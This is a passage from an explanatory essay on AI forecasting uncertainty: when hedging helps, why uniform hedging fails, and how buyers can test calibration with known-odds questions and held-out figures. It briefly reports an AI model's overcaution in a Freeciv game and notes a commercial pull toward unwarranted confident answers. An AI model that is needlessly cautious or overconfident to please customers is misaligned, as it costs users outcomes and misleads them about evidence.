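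If an AI says which kind of uncertainty a question involves, the user can better decide whether to wait, investigate or insure. More research may reveal whether a particular roof leaks, but it won't reveal the date of a storm next winter. One sentence about this is probably enough. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people trust answers more without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a long passage about uncertainty could make the forecast seem better founded than it is.

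Naming what would change the answer helps most when the user can act later. FutureSearch gives the example of asking when a government will lift a ban. The overall forecast is "wide, mushy" because it mixes several possible reasons for the ban, and the forecast for each reason is narrower. The user can then watch for signs of the real reason. But watching takes effort, and some users will react to every headline. This approach also leaves users to do part of the thinking, which may be an advantage. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that forecasts are often valuable for the thinking they require as well as for the final number, and that people who hand the task to a machine miss out on that thinking.

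People are right to complain about hedging when an adviser hedges everything equally, because readers then learn to ignore the hedges, as the bilingual participants seem to have done in Japanese. Excessive caution can also do harm. In one Freeciv game, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player lost research as a result. Users may also dislike an adviser that won't commit. When Ming gave 30 people a model that asked questions instead of answering them, they rated their satisfaction at about 1 to 2 out of 10. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to supply definite answers even when the evidence doesn't support them. The remedy is for a model to vary its doubt with the question, stating the boiling point of water plainly and giving odds about the housing market.

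### Testing a model before relying on it

A high place in a forecasting tournament doesn't show that a model expresses appropriate uncertainty on unforecastable questions. Harford explains that the typical superforecaster's score on ForecastBench, 68.9, is what someone would get by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't. Systems that match the best people are therefore still far from certainty, and their average score includes many questions that were nearly settled.

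Questions with known odds allow a quicker check because nobody has to wait for the outcome. A buyer can copy the method of LifeEval, the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, by asking a model to guess a 25-year-old American man's age at death and to give the chance that the guess is right to within one year. No guess has more than about a 10% chance, so an answer of 30% is overconfident whatever the age guessed. Repeating this for about twenty combinations of age, sex and allowed error shows whether the model's confidence falls when the question gets harder. The buyer should ask each question in a new conversation and in the words a customer would use, since a model may answer carefully only when the prompt asks for probabilities.

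A model may have memorised the life tables, so some questions should require a fresh calculation, such as the chance that ten dice total exactly 35. That is the most likely total, but its chance is only about 7%. The buyer can also ask separately for the chance that a boom will end in each of the next five years, and check that the answers don't add up to more than 100%.

None of this shows how a model handles questions without stable odds. To test that, a buyer needs outcomes from the field in which they will use the model. They could collect 50 figures published after the model's training data ended, such as regional house prices or company sales, turn off web search, and ask the model for an 80% range for each. A calibrated model's ranges should contain about 40 of the figures. If the outcomes are independent, the count will be between 35 and 45 about 95% of the time, so 30 would be a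 clear sign of overconfidence. The figures should come from different periods to make independence more likely. The buyer should also check that the ranges aren't much wider than the swings in past data.
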